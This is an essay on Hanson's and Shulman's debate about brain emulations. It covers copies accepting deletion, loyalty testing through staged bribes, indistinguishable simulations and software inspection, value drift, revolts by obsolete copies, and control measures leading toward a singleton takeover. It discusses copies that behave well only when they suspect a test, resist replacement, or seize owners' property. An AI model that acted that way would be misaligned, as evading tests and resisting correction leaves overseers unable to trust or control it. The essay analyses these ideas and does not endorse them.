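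The same logic explains Hanson's remark in The Age of Em that emulations want productivity to vary little among workers but a lot among trainees. An employer's output depends on the average productivity of its workers, but the employer needs to keep only its best trainee. If the results of 1,000 trainees are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will on average be about 16% above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1%, it will be only about 3% above. Some of the top score will be luck, so a careful employer would retest the best trainee before making a million copies of it.

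All of this becomes very expensive if the unsuccessful copies can insist on staying. If 1,000 copies each cost $12,000 a year to run, a one-month trial costs $1 million. Keeping the 999 unsuccessful copies running afterwards costs about $12 million a year, which grows to about $240 million a year after twenty rounds. Some of them could earn part of their running costs, since a lawyer who took the second-best course can still work as a lawyer. But once wages have fallen to what the improved copies need, she can't earn enough to cover hers. Copies left impaired or mentally ill by experimental changes to their brains might not be able to work at all. Shulman called the ability to delete failures "essential" for experiments that alter brains.

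He also pointed out that some discoveries would work only for the emulation used in the experiment. Tom's lineage can adopt a new way of teaching contract law if it suits everybody, but if it depends on a quirk of Ruth's memory, only her copies benefit, and her lineage's lead grows with every round of experiments. The more discoveries are of this kind, the greater the advantage for a lineage whose members are willing to be experimented on.

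### Reasons to accept deletion

Shulman's first reason for accepting deletion comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what he called Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of such links. *What Matters in Survival* explains that Relation R, unlike identity, can branch. If someone divides into two people, both can stand in Relation R to her, even though she can't be identical to both.

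Parfit's Branch-Line Case resembles the situation of a short-lived copy. A scanner records a man's body and builds a Replica of him on Mars but leaves the original alive on Earth. The original learns that he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his Replica, who is plainly someone else, because the Replica feels nothing when the original pinches himself. In a later account of the case, Parfit (1987) has the Replica tell him not to worry, because the Replica will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit concluded that the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

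If he was right, a copy of Ruth that started at nine and faces deletion at ten has little to fear. Other Ruths share all her memories up to nine and will carry on with her plans. Only the last hour disappears, just as the dying man's last few days do.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* questions whether Parfit's case supports his conclusion. Relation R also holds between the two branches of someone who has divided, because they are linked through their shared past. It is odd to say that a woman survives as somebody sitting next to her, so Relation R may not capture what people ordinarily mean by survival. The paper nevertheless treats this as largely a fault of terminology that leaves the wider significance of Parfit's argument intact. A copy who accepts deletion on Parfit's grounds therefore has to care about her relatives' future much as she would about her own, not merely believe that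 she will wake up as one of them.

A comparison Hanson made in 1994 relies less on philosophy. He considered copies that lose their hardware when a risky venture fails. Many people would dread this, he wrote, but others might think it not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their memories since they were last copied. Shulman applied the comparison to an emulation that is replaced by a copy made the night before.

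The comparison between deleting a copy and forgetting part of a drunken evening is most persuasive when the copy has lived for only an hour or so. A copy that has run separately for ten years may have a marriage and a career that no other copy shares. Even for a short-lived copy, the two cases differ, because someone who drinks too much at a party expects to wake up the next morning, whereas the copy expects somebody very like her to wake up. Parfit and his critics disagree about whether that difference matters, so the comparison is more a description of an attitude toward deletion than an argument for it.

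A person can also regard deletion as her death and accept it for the sake of something else. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they do, might accept deletion if the replacement would do more good. Neither has to believe anything unusual about personal identity. Both need a cause, though, and it is harder to see why someone who regards deletion as death would accept it to save a law firm money. Her acceptance is easier to explain if she cares about her clan and knows that the clan keeps the profit.

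Shulman's last argument starts with an emulation, A, who cares only about her own future selves. She plans to make two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. Suppose they later have one machine between them, and C has a client while B has none. A would want B to give up the machine. But if B inherits A's attitude, B cares only about her own future selves, and C isn't one of them, so B keeps the machine. Because A can foresee this, she has a selfish reason to change her copies' attitudes, perhaps by the experimental training methods described above, so that B and C care about each other as much as she cares about both.

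A has to change before she makes the copies, because once the two exist, B no longer has A's reason to change. A might also want her copies to share without wanting either of them deleted. If she thinks the end of any future self is a disaster, she may prefer not to make two copies when there will be only one machine. The argument explains how a self-concerned emulation might produce copies loyal to one another, but it leads to deletion only if A cares more about what her copies achieve together than about whether each of them lasts.

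Shulman expected the best candidates for copying to be productive and to have suitable values and views on identity. An employer would need to find someone good at the job who already thought in one of these ways, but would not have to settle the philosophical questions.

### What philosophers say

To show that such people exist, Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, which asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere from new matter. At the 99 departments the organisers targeted, 36% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% thought the person dies. When the organisers repeated the question in 2020, 36% at comparable departments chose survival and 34% chose death. Among all 2020 respondents, a much broader group, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death.

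The 2020 survey also had a question closer to Hanson's scenario, about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. About 28% of those who answered thought the person would survive, and 54% thought the person would die. Emulations might be much less worried than philosophers, though, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. Many volunteers would presumably regard uploading as survival, or not much mind if it isn't.

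Neither question is about copies that exist side by side. In the teletransporter case, the original is gone by the time the replica appears. Shulman acknowledged that the question covers an emulation's "descendants" but not its "copy-siblings". A philosopher could believe that she survives teletransportation and still refuse to die while her replica stood beside her. Another who answered "death" might agree with Parfit that having an exact replica is about as good as surviving. The survey shows that it is common for people who have thought about replacement to accept it, but a questionnaire is poor evidence of how anyone would behave with an hour left to live.

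### The copy that has to stop

Suppose that Ruth agrees at 8.59 to make a one-hour copy of herself, and the operator makes it at nine. Both women remember agreeing, but one then learns that she is the copy and will be deleted before the evening she could look forward to a minute earlier. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, objects on these grounds that a short-lived copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity, and that deleting it could be a huge source of conflict.

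Ruth's earlier consent doesn't obviously settle the matter. If the copy is a new person, Ruth agreed to give up someone else's life, and if it is still Ruth, she is free to change her mind.

Hanson responds, in a passage quoted in Reason, that deleting every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but deleting one made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small loss". The reviewer commented, "Really?" Hanson is clearly right from the employer's side, since the saved state can replace the copy at once. For the copy herself, the loss is small only if she already holds something like Parfit's view. She is at least better placed than a member of an obsolete lineage facing mass eviction, who might leave no running relatives.

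The argument from selection is more convincing, at least as a prediction. Slate Star Codex argues that it hardly matters whether the relaxed view of deletion is true, because some emulations will hold it, volunteer for short-term work and outcompete the rest. In 1994 Hanson likewise expected evolution to favour people who treat losing a copy like forgetting a party. This requires people to keep that attitude after discovering that they are the copy, and some who sincerely expect to stay calm would be wrong about themselves.

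An employer could test whether copies will accept deletion. If 500 copies started from one saved state have each finished an hour's work and stopped without protest, the next will probably do the same, because it begins with the same memories and mood. That record would be weaker evidence for a new kind of task. A copy that spends its hour proofreading has little to lose, but one that makes a friend or nearly solves a problem it cares about might want another day. So the case for willing deletion is strong for short, routine work and weaker for longer or more absorbing work.

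The reviewer in Reason also noted that copies that wanted to rebel could do little to save themselves, because their originators would give them only the energy and computing time that the task required. That might stop them from escaping, but it would not make them willing, and a copy that has to be stopped by force does not meet Shulman's definition of a superorganism. They could also still do the job badly, for example if an angry lawyer with 40 minutes left hid a ruinous clause in a contract.

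Threats would not easily replace goodwill as a way to motivate short-lived copies. Caplan asked on Econlib why the creators of emulations would not motivate them with the threat of pain or sudden death. Threatening deletion would not motivate a copy that faces deletion anyway, so an employer would have to threaten pain. Hanson argues in his book that pain is rarely useful in advanced jobs, since employers today hardly ever use it. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard under fear of execution. If Caplan is right, an employer might get short-lived copies to work without their consent, but their output would then be evidence of coercion rather than willingness to die for the group.

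Employers could offer short-lived copies retirement instead of deleting them. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes Hanson's short-lived copies as working for as little as a few minutes and then enjoying a long retirement at a slower speed. One such retirement costs very little, but a machine that runs one-hour copies around the clock at human speed produces 24 retirees a day, or 8,760 a year. If each runs at a thousandth of human speed, the retirees together cost as much to run as the original machine after about six weeks, and nearly nine times as much after a year. At a millionth of human speed, a year's retirees cost less than 1% as much as the machine, but each experiences only about half a minute of retirement per calendar year.

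Storage would be cheaper still. If emulations can afford to save a state every few minutes, an employer could presumably afford to keep one final snapshot of each copy that works for an hour. Peak-state copying and experiments on copies need only the machine, so neither requires anyone to erase that snapshot. A copy could then stop work with some hope of starting again, although no one would have much reason to pay to restart one copy of a lawyer when thousands of others also remember drafting a lease.

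## What keeps copies loyal to one another

Members of Shulman's superorganisms must stop work on schedule and, while they are running, pursue the group's aims even if a rival offers them money or a machine of their own. Copies might pursue those aims because they come from the same person, because someone chose and tested that person for loyalty, or because an operator replaces each copy before experience can change it. Hanson's clans depend mostly on shared origin, while Shulman's superorganisms depend more on testing and replacement.

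### Sacrifice among clonal animals

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is how many extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. Relatedness is a half between full siblings and an eighth between first cousins. An animal that gives up two offspring must help a full sibling have more than four extra. Between clones *r* is 1, so more than two is enough.

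Some clonal animals make extreme sacrifices. Aphids reproduce without mating for much of the year, so a colony often consists of one female's genetic duplicates. In a few species, some of the young become soldiers that attack predators and never reproduce. In the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, an egg laid inside a moth's egg divides into a thousand or more embryos. Most grow into adult wasps, but some become soldier larvae, which kill rival parasites inside the moth caterpillar and die there without maturing. Female soldiers also kill many of their brothers, which develop from a separate egg and so aren't their clones.

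Even among clones, altruism evolves only if its benefit to the recipient (*B*) exceeds its cost to the altruist (*C*). Aphid colonies are often clonal, but only about one aphid species in a hundred has soldiers. Shulman likewise wrote that the evolution of superorganisms, whether of insects or emulations, depends on how much there is to gain from cooperation. He argued that emulations would gain a great deal, citing the increases in output from short-lived copies and from experiments.

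A saved state could act as the gene for emulations. If Ruth, the emulated contract lawyer, is disposed to help her copies, each copy starts with the same disposition, and her lineage spreads if the help benefits the copies more than it harms the helper. But Hamilton's rule describes what spreads over many generations, and the first emulations would have minds that evolved under other conditions. Our ancestors' closest relatives were nearly always parents, children and siblings, with a relatedness of a half. Identical twins make up only about four in every thousand births, so selection had little opportunity to produce a special devotion to them. People also seem to learn whom to treat as close kin partly by growing up together, and an emulation would not have grown up with its copies.

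### How identical twins behave

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that psychologists can study. Several experiments compare them with fraternal twins, who also grow up together but are no more closely related than other siblings.

One of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about her own points does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but one who values her partner's points as highly as her own does better by cooperating. Her cooperation raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 if her partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if her partner defects.

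Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, gave a game of this kind to 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82. The identical twins cooperated more often and sustained cooperation better. This fits Hamilton's rule, but a difference of degree between two kinds of sibling falls well short of showing that identical twins value each other's winnings as their own.

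Cooperation also depends on how often the parties interact. *Happy for Us not Them*, a study of adolescents' reactions to other people's rewards, notes that strangers seldom cooperate if they play only once, but that answering each move in kind is a fairly stable strategy in repeated play. Ordinary partners therefore cooperate partly because they expect to deal with each other again. A copy that exists for an hour has few interactions ahead of it, so its good behaviour has to come from attachment to its relatives or from something the clan does.

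Identical twins don't always cooperate better than fraternal ones. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity in 7- to 9-year-old twins*, Loh and Elliott (1998) watched 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore play a marble-pulling game. When the twins had to take turns getting the reward, the fraternal pairs competed more, as the researchers had predicted. When every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, and fought over which end of the apparatus to use. The researchers found no link between competitiveness and how parents treated the twins or how much time the twins spent together. They suggested that identical twins may be less certain which of them is dominant.

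The quarrel over the apparatus is the more interesting result for emulations, since the children had nothing to gain from it. Suppose two copies of Ruth have to split a job, with one negotiating and the other proofreading. They are equally good at both tasks, both would rather negotiate, and neither has seniority. They could argue over the roles even if their fee were the same either way. A clan could avoid this if Ruth agreed, before being copied, to let the operator assign the roles by lot.

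Similarity also helps people to coordinate without talking. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions both individually and while trying to match their twin. Identical twins agreed significantly more often than either of the other groups. This could be useful to copies who can't communicate, but it doesn't make them loyal, because a copy that can guess what another will do can also use that to cheat it.

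New copies would be far better at this than twins. If an operator starts two copies of Ruth from the same state and gives them the same inputs, they will make the same choice, apart from any randomness in the software. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will both cooperate or both defect. Some decision theorists conclude that each copy should therefore cooperate, even if she is selfish. Others disagree, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. The argument weakens once one copy has a machine and the other doesn't, because they no longer face the same choice.

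Twin studies may underestimate how well copies cooperate, since twins share genes and an upbringing but not memories. They could also overestimate it, because twins have had years to get used to each other, and results from pairs of children playing for marbles may not carry over to a million adults competing for machines. The studies give some reason to expect that copies would on average get on better than siblings do, though with some quarrels that siblings would not have.

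### From quarrelling twins to trusted clans

Hanson became more confident in copies' loyalty over the years. In 1994 he thought that families of copies might range from the very loyal to those that "might fight constantly". In 2008 he doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel. He argued that projects seeking profit would choose people for their earning power and for staying sane as emulations, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints this explanation alongside his remark about quarrelling twins.

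Shulman replied that the copies would know they had to hold their cartel together to avoid ruinous competition, and that they could vote on disputes and impose the results on one another by force. His paper two years later described a stronger kind of unity, in which members with the same stable aims need no outside enforcement.

By 2016 Hanson expected emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. This needn't contradict what he wrote in 1994, because competition could remove quarrelsome clans and leave loyal ones. He expects it to favour personalities good at governing others like themselves. But he also expects clans to promote unity by keeping their members from arguing or competing with one another, a precaution they wouldn't need if a common origin guaranteed harmony.

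Even if Hanson is right that clan members would trust one another more than twins do, that is far from being willing to die for one another. A man might let his brother use his bank account but refuse to give up his house for him. The trust Hanson forecasts would let clan members borrow money together or accept liability for one another, but a superorganism also needs members who are willing to sacrifice themselves.

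*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about a world of human clones, likewise predicts deep loyalty within clans, partly because each clan would accumulate knowledge suited to its members. A clan prone to coeliac disease might cook without gluten for so long that someone who left would fall ill without knowing why. But the essay also predicts considerable political disagreement within clans, because political and religious values are not very heritable. Copying an emulation would preserve its opinions too, so emulation clans would avoid this disagreement until their members' experiences diverged.

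### Choosing and testing the original

Shulman's argument holds even if the average person would not get on with her copies, because an organiser can look for an exceptional person who would. In the comments Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he imagined a project that scans clever people who share an ideology and have the right expertise. A company might instead scan the close friends and relatives of its chief executive. Hanson had assumed profit would decide who was scanned. Shulman called this "a big if", since he expected any president who understood the stakes to nationalise the company.

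An organiser who insists on loyalty has to accept less ability. Suppose that one person in a hundred is loyal enough and that loyalty is unrelated to skill. The organiser then has to choose the best of 100 million people instead of 10 billion. On the assumptions Hanson used to estimate the best worker's lead, the loyal worker would be about 15% less productive. In a competitive market for machines, a lineage with that disadvantage and nothing to offset it would lose. But if loyalty is what makes people accept short-lived copying, which at least doubles output, the loyal lineage would still be much more productive than its rivals.

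Loyalty to a project also depends on whom the project is directed against. Shulman pointed out that the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported Communism, but had more success keeping them from the Nazis. An organiser would therefore have to know how a candidate would act towards a range of causes and opponents, including some that don't yet exist.

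Shulman proposed testing copies' loyalty exhaustively with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. In a staged situation, an operator might start a copy from a saved state, have an actor offer it a bribe, record its answer and then delete it. The saved state contains no memory of the test, so the operator can repeat it with a larger bribe. Shulman had suggested in 2008 that copies could be "tested to destruction". An operator could keep up the pressure until a copy gave in and then employ another copy that had never been through the test, which would be impossible with a human recruit.

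Larger clans need more tests. If 1,000 copies of Ruth each receive a slightly different offer and all refuse, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would accept an offer of this kind. That may be enough for a firm with ten lawyers, but a clan of a million could still include 3,000 members who would take the money. To lower the limit to one in a million, the operator needs about three million refusals. If a machine costs $12,000 a year to run, an hour on it costs about $1.40, so three million one-hour tests cost roughly $4 million, or twice that if another emulation plays the briber. A clan of a million costs $12 billion a year to run and could easily afford this.

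Loyalty tests that involve many characters would be harder to stage. Hanson expects virtual worlds to have few convincing artificial characters, because an intelligent one usually costs too much to run. An operator could cheaply test whether a copy would take a bribe in a private meeting, but not whether it would join a city-wide uprising.

The statistics also apply only to offers like those in the tests. Human recruits differ, so some will probably resist an unforeseen temptation even if others give in, but a million copies of Ruth might all give in.

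A disloyal copy that recognises a test will behave well until the test is over. Hanson describes emulations that agree to be placed now and then in simulations they can't distinguish from reality at the time. When something unusual happens, they suspect a simulation, so they are especially loyal and reliable in those situations.

Suppose an operator stages nine false bribes for every real one. A copy that can't tell them apart has a 90% chance of being caught if she accepts. If a bribe is worth *G* to her and she would lose *L* if caught, a selfish copy accepts only if 0.1*G* > 0.9*L*, so the bribe must be worth more than nine times what she stands to lose. The threat therefore works well on a copy with a career or a retirement to protect. A copy facing deletion at the end of the hour has little to lose, unless she cares what happens to her relatives when the operator stops using their saved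 state. If she does, she already has some of the loyalty that the threat was supposed to replace.

Frequent simulations also make the test results harder to interpret. If Ruth refuses every bribe because she suspects a test, the operator learns that the threat of testing deters her, but not what she would do without it. An operator who keeps only the copies that pass may be selecting the ones best at spotting tests.

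This is presumably why Shulman wanted to observe the software as well. Hanson noted in 1994 that emulations may have more conscious control over their faces and so give fewer unintended signs of lying. Someone inspecting the software could have one copy of Ruth answer a question truthfully, have another lie, and look for the difference in their simulated brains. Because both copies start from the same state, most other differences between them would be small. This might expose a lie told under questioning, but it is much less likely to reveal a loyalty that Ruth has never had to think about, particularly if nobody understands how the emulated brain works above the level of its small units. Hanson expects emulations to be able to read only the surface of one another's minds.

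### Replacing copies before they drift

Tests show how copies behave soon after they start from a saved state, before their values have had time to drift. To counter drift, Shulman proposes that each member consent to deletion after a limited time, so that a fresh copy can take over.

He cited an online debate between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes (Hanson and Hughes 2006) for the worry that copies would drift apart. They debated whether public policy should treat a clan of poor copies as a single rich person. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately because he expected them to diverge quickly. Hughes broadly agreed, but added that copies might never develop separate identities if they were networked tightly enough. Neither offered evidence of how fast copies would diverge, and Hanson was more concerned with what society would owe copies than with whether they would betray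 each other.

How much frequent replacement helps depends on how loyalty drifts. Suppose that a copy's loyalty moves up or down at random by about one unit each day, and that she is disloyal if it is at least ten units below where it started. Random steps partly cancel out, so the typical change after *t* days is √*t* units. In a clan of a million, about 160,000 copies would be disloyal after 100 days, about 23,000 after 25 days, and about 80 after a week. With these invented figures, replacing copies every 25 days instead of every 100 would cut the number who are disloyal when replaced to about a seventh, rather than a quarter.

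Drift might also be slower in emulations than in young people. Hanson expects most emulations to have lived for 50 years or more and to have stronger attachments than younger ones. The inflexibility that eventually makes old workers uncompetitive could help keep them loyal until then.

Replacement is much less useful against sudden changes. A copy might learn something in her first hour that turns her against the clan, and if all the copies read the same news, they might all turn at once. Fresh copies also don't remember attempts to corrupt earlier copies. An outsider can try a different argument on Ruth every day, and an argument that works once will probably work on the next copy. The clan would have to record these conversations and brief each new copy about them, which takes time.

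Replacement also takes up working time. If Ruth returns to the same saved state every week, she has to catch up on new laws and the clan's current cases. If that takes a day, the clan loses a seventh of her time, and if the operator replaced her every day, she would never get any work done. Catching up takes longer as the saved state gets older, so a schedule that works in the first month may be unworkable after five years.

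Taking a new snapshot after Ruth has studied avoids this, but the snapshot also saves any change in her loyalties. In 2008 Shulman proposed that earlier versions of an emulation should test how learning had affected its values. An earlier Ruth could question the newly trained one, and if she was satisfied, the operator would start all later copies from the new snapshot. The earlier Ruth is a good judge of what she cares about, but she may be less able to judge whether the new Ruth has changed her mind about a client for good reasons, since she doesn't know what the new Ruth has learned.

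Small changes can accumulate over many updates. If each version tests only its immediate successor, the hundredth version of Ruth might want things that would have appalled the first, even though every version passed its test. The copies running then would still agree with one another because they start from the same state. Updating one shared state therefore works well for keeping copies loyal to one another but poorly for keeping them loyal to the founders' aims. To protect those aims, the clan would have to keep reviving the first Ruth to test new versions, although she would understand less of the work each year.

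Replacement can preserve other relationships too. Hanson suggested in 1994 that teams who work well together might be copied together. If an operator saves Ruth and Tom at the same moment and always restarts them as a pair, both remember the same friendship, even though they belong to different clans. But if the operator replaces Ruth from the same old snapshot every week and leaves Tom running, he will eventually remember years with her that she doesn't, because her memories include only the time before the snapshot and the few days since her last restart.

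### When copies want the same thing for themselves

Replacing copies often enough might keep their aims identical, but identical aims can still conflict. In the 2008 discussion that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the economist James Miller described ten people on an island with limited food. Each wants to live as long as possible, so any one of them might do best by killing the rest. Miller was talking about people in general, but the example applies equally well to ten copies of one person. If the food would keep one copy alive for 100 days, ten who share it equally live for ten days each. All ten might want "that I survive", but "I" refers to a different copy in each case.

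If ten copies of Ruth all want a particular hospital to stay open but have only one machine between them, they have a common reason to give it to whichever copy can do the most for the hospital. They might disagree about which copy that is, but more information could settle the argument. Among the copies on the island, it could make things worse, because each would learn exactly how much she stood to gain from the others' deaths.

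A self-concerned emulation could prevent this conflict by changing her copies' attitudes before she makes them, as Shulman suggested. Resetting the copies to a saved state wouldn't prevent it if that state is also self-concerned, because each fresh copy would have as much reason to resist being replaced as the last.

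## Would copies facing replacement revolt?

A million copies of the same worker who all learn in the same week that they are obsolete might be able to resist replacement effectively, while a single copy that resisted would only inconvenience its employer. Shulman (2008) raised this possibility in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 23 November 2008. He argued that the owners of the machines would either lose them to such workers or have so much control over the workers that someone could use it to take over the world.

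### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman began with Hanson's assumptions. An emulation without capital can't save at subsistence wages, and if she stops paying for her machine, its owner repossesses it, which Hanson called eviction. An emulation with capital can invest it, but earns no better return than other investors.

At first, emulations would lose their jobs mainly to emulations of newly scanned people who were better at the work. Shulman expected training to matter more later. Workers on subsistence wages couldn't spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor would pay to train one copy, then make more copies of it and recover the money from their wages. The untrained copies would lose their jobs and then their machines, possibly to copies of the same person who happened to get the training. This would happen again whenever employers wanted different skills.

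In Shulman's example, millions of programmers copied from one woman, Alice, live in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they specialise in, and copies of another emulation, Bob, already know it and charge less. The Alices can see Google will soon evict them. Shulman asked whether they would comply peacefully or use "politics, violence, and any means necessary" to get enough capital to keep existing. Many other emulations would expect the same fate and might join them.

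He summed up the argument in four steps:

1. Investors seek the highest return, so the most productive emulations come to make up the great majority of the population.
2. Most of the gains go to whoever paid for the scanning, training and hardware, so most emulations stay poor.
3. The power to act politically or violently depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership of capital.
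4. The owners will therefore probably lose their property unless they can make emulations obey at the cost of their own lives, either by force or by controlling what they want.

Shulman argued that humans can keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario only if whole lineages regularly submit to what he called genocide, even though most of the population expects to be next. But if owners can secure that much obedience, he argued, someone could use equally obedient emulations to establish a singleton by force.

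The third step is less secure than the others. The Alices run on hardware that somebody else can switch off, which gives Google an advantage that no employer has over human strikers. But emulated engineers would probably run the server farm, so Google would need some emulations to help it evict others. The Bobs are the obvious candidates, since they get the machines, but they might hesitate to help establish a practice that will eventually be used on them.

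### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He pointed out that hunters couldn't have foreseen how farming life would work, nor could farmers have foreseen industrial life, and that each new way of life at first seemed immoral to people used to the old one. He then argued that people with an ordinary range of personalities had accepted mass slavery, the killing of unproductive slaves and old people, and even genocide in poor cultures that supported these practices. Few of those cultures were totalitarian. He thought modern people find such things intolerable because they are rich enough to afford "luxurious attitudes".

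This is reasonable evidence that a society can impose early death on many people without constant revolt or an all-powerful ruler. It is weaker evidence that the victims accepted their fate, since many of them couldn't resist. An old man whose village leaves him to die is frail and alone, and may have done the same to his own father, whereas the Alices are millions of experts at their most capable. Hanson later reported in *The Future of Slavery* (2016) that owners who worked slaves to death provoked more revolts, which also counts against him here. And the first emulations would probably be copies of people from rich countries, who would bring their luxurious attitudes with them.

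The rest of Hanson's reply is more practical. Lenders would expect trouble when workers became obsolete and would plan for it. Where emulations were free, lenders might have to promise them a retirement good enough to make them accept the loan, perhaps "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". He also listed six ways to avoid revolts without slavery:

- Fit bodies with hardware that can track and disable them when repossession is due.
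- Introduce better versions slowly, so that rebels find it harder to agree on a moment to act.
- Avoid housing copies that will become obsolete at similar times in nearby hardware.
- Prefer clans whose members have trained in several ways, so that the clan outlasts any one skill.
- Train emulations with no history of revolt, even in simulated uprisings.
- Let other copies of the same person own the bodies and "pull the plug".

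Hanson didn't know which would work best, but he bet that something would.

As a rough comparison, suppose that each of a million Alices costs $12,000 a year to run and that a Bob does 10% more work on the same machine. If Google replaces the Alices evenly over 100 weeks, only 10,000 face eviction in any one week, but Google gives up about $1.15 billion of output while it waits. The remaining Alices can also work out when their own turn will come. Retirement is cheaper, because an Alice running at a thousandth of human speed costs $12 a year. At 5% interest, a fund of $240 would support her indefinitely, and a million such funds would cost $240 million.

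Hanson thought cultures that managed without retirement guarantees would have a substantial competitive advantage. On these figures the advantage is tiny, because $240 is about a week of an Alice's wages. But she might not want the retirement that money would buy, because she would experience less than nine hours in each calendar year and couldn't react in time if the owner broke the promise. Still, a worker with a retirement to lose has less reason to risk an uprising.

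Training a clan in several skills leaves fewer copies out of work when one skill becomes obsolete. If a fifth of all Alices use the obsolete language and the rest use four others, most of the clan still has jobs and a reason to keep the peace. This may comfort the evicted fifth if they care about the clan's survival, and those who care only about themselves could at least ask their working relatives for help. Eviction might also be easier to accept if other Alices owned the machines, because the owners would remember most of the same life. But a clan of subsistence workers would first have to buy the machines, which probably means taking a share of its members' wages for years.

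In the comments, Shulman said he had already considered such methods and agreed that they could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's. He argued that Hanson's scenario implied powerful methods of control, and asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to set up a singleton. Hanson replied, without giving a probability, that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither ability came close to producing a totalitarian world regime. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how one could arise, but that explaining it would take several posts.

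Hanson answers half of the dilemma. Retirement, gradual replacement and varied training would make revolt less likely without requiring any copy to die obediently, so Shulman was wrong to think that only extreme control could protect the owners. Switching off a copy of Alice also takes much less control than making her fight well. Even if a thousand firms could each evict their own copies, they would not together form a single world ruler.

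But a government that wanted an obedient army could use Hanson's trackers and simulated uprisings, and Shulman's argument requires only one government to try this while it is ahead. The superorganisms in Shulman's 2010 paper would suit that purpose better than the Alices, because the loyalty that makes their members accept replacement would also make them reliable soldiers. The danger that remains after Hanson's reply therefore depends more on whether a government could find and test people with such loyalty than on how landlords deal with tenants who can't pay.

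### Short people and tall people

In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared emulations who might revolt by refusing to repay their loans and seizing other people's capital with children who might refuse to repay student loans or fund their parents' pensions. He also asked what would happen if short people rose up one night and killed all the tall people. He argued that most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members could coordinate, but that this rarely happens. In his example, short people have reason to hold back because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be the next victims, with no obvious end to the killing.

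Hanson's 2009 post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains that organising an attack on a minority takes a lot of effort, so the minority must own enough to make it worthwhile. A successful attack also makes the next one easier to organise, so anyone who joins has more reason to fear being attacked later. A well-integrated minority is harder to attack because its members hear of the plan early, can retaliate or suggest another target, and have friends and customers who would suffer if they disappeared.

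The comparison with short people fits the Alices badly. Short people have lives and property to lose if the law breaks down, but an Alice due to be evicted on Friday has very little to lose. The Alices also don't have to find one another or discover whether they agree, because they know they share a workplace, a grievance and a way of thinking. The argument applies better to the emulations whose help the Alices would need. A Bob with a new job and some savings has good reason to fear what might follow if the Alices seized Google's property.

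In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, examined Hanson's reasoning. In her account, law works because a large majority is committed to siding with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. Anyone who wants to break that commitment has to recruit others secretly, and each person approached may report the plot. She thought a clear dividing line in society would weaken both of Hanson's deterrents. People on one side could expect each other to join an attack without having to ask. If no other line were as obvious, they could also expect the attacks to stop after the first.

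The division between humans and emulations is about as clear as one can be. If humans owned most of the machines and emulations did most of the work, it would also separate owners from tenants. Grace added that the safety of left-handed people is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people wouldn't want to rob them even if they could. She thought a varied mixture of minds, with trade and friendship between them, would help make the division less clear.

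Hanson gave similar advice in 1994. He noted that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and that slaves and segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and lend through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any artificial intelligence capable of wanting to revolt.

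Salib and Goldstein (Virginia Law Review, 2026) have since made a related case for AI systems. Their game-theoretic models imply that under present law humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would be very costly. They propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as making contracts and holding property. Such rights do less for an obsolete Alice, who may legally own property but has none, than for an emulation who has savings or something to sell. In *Prefer Law to Values*, also from 2009, Hanson advised people to welcome capable, law-abiding newcomers without worrying much about their values, but conceded that very unhappy newcomers might revolt.

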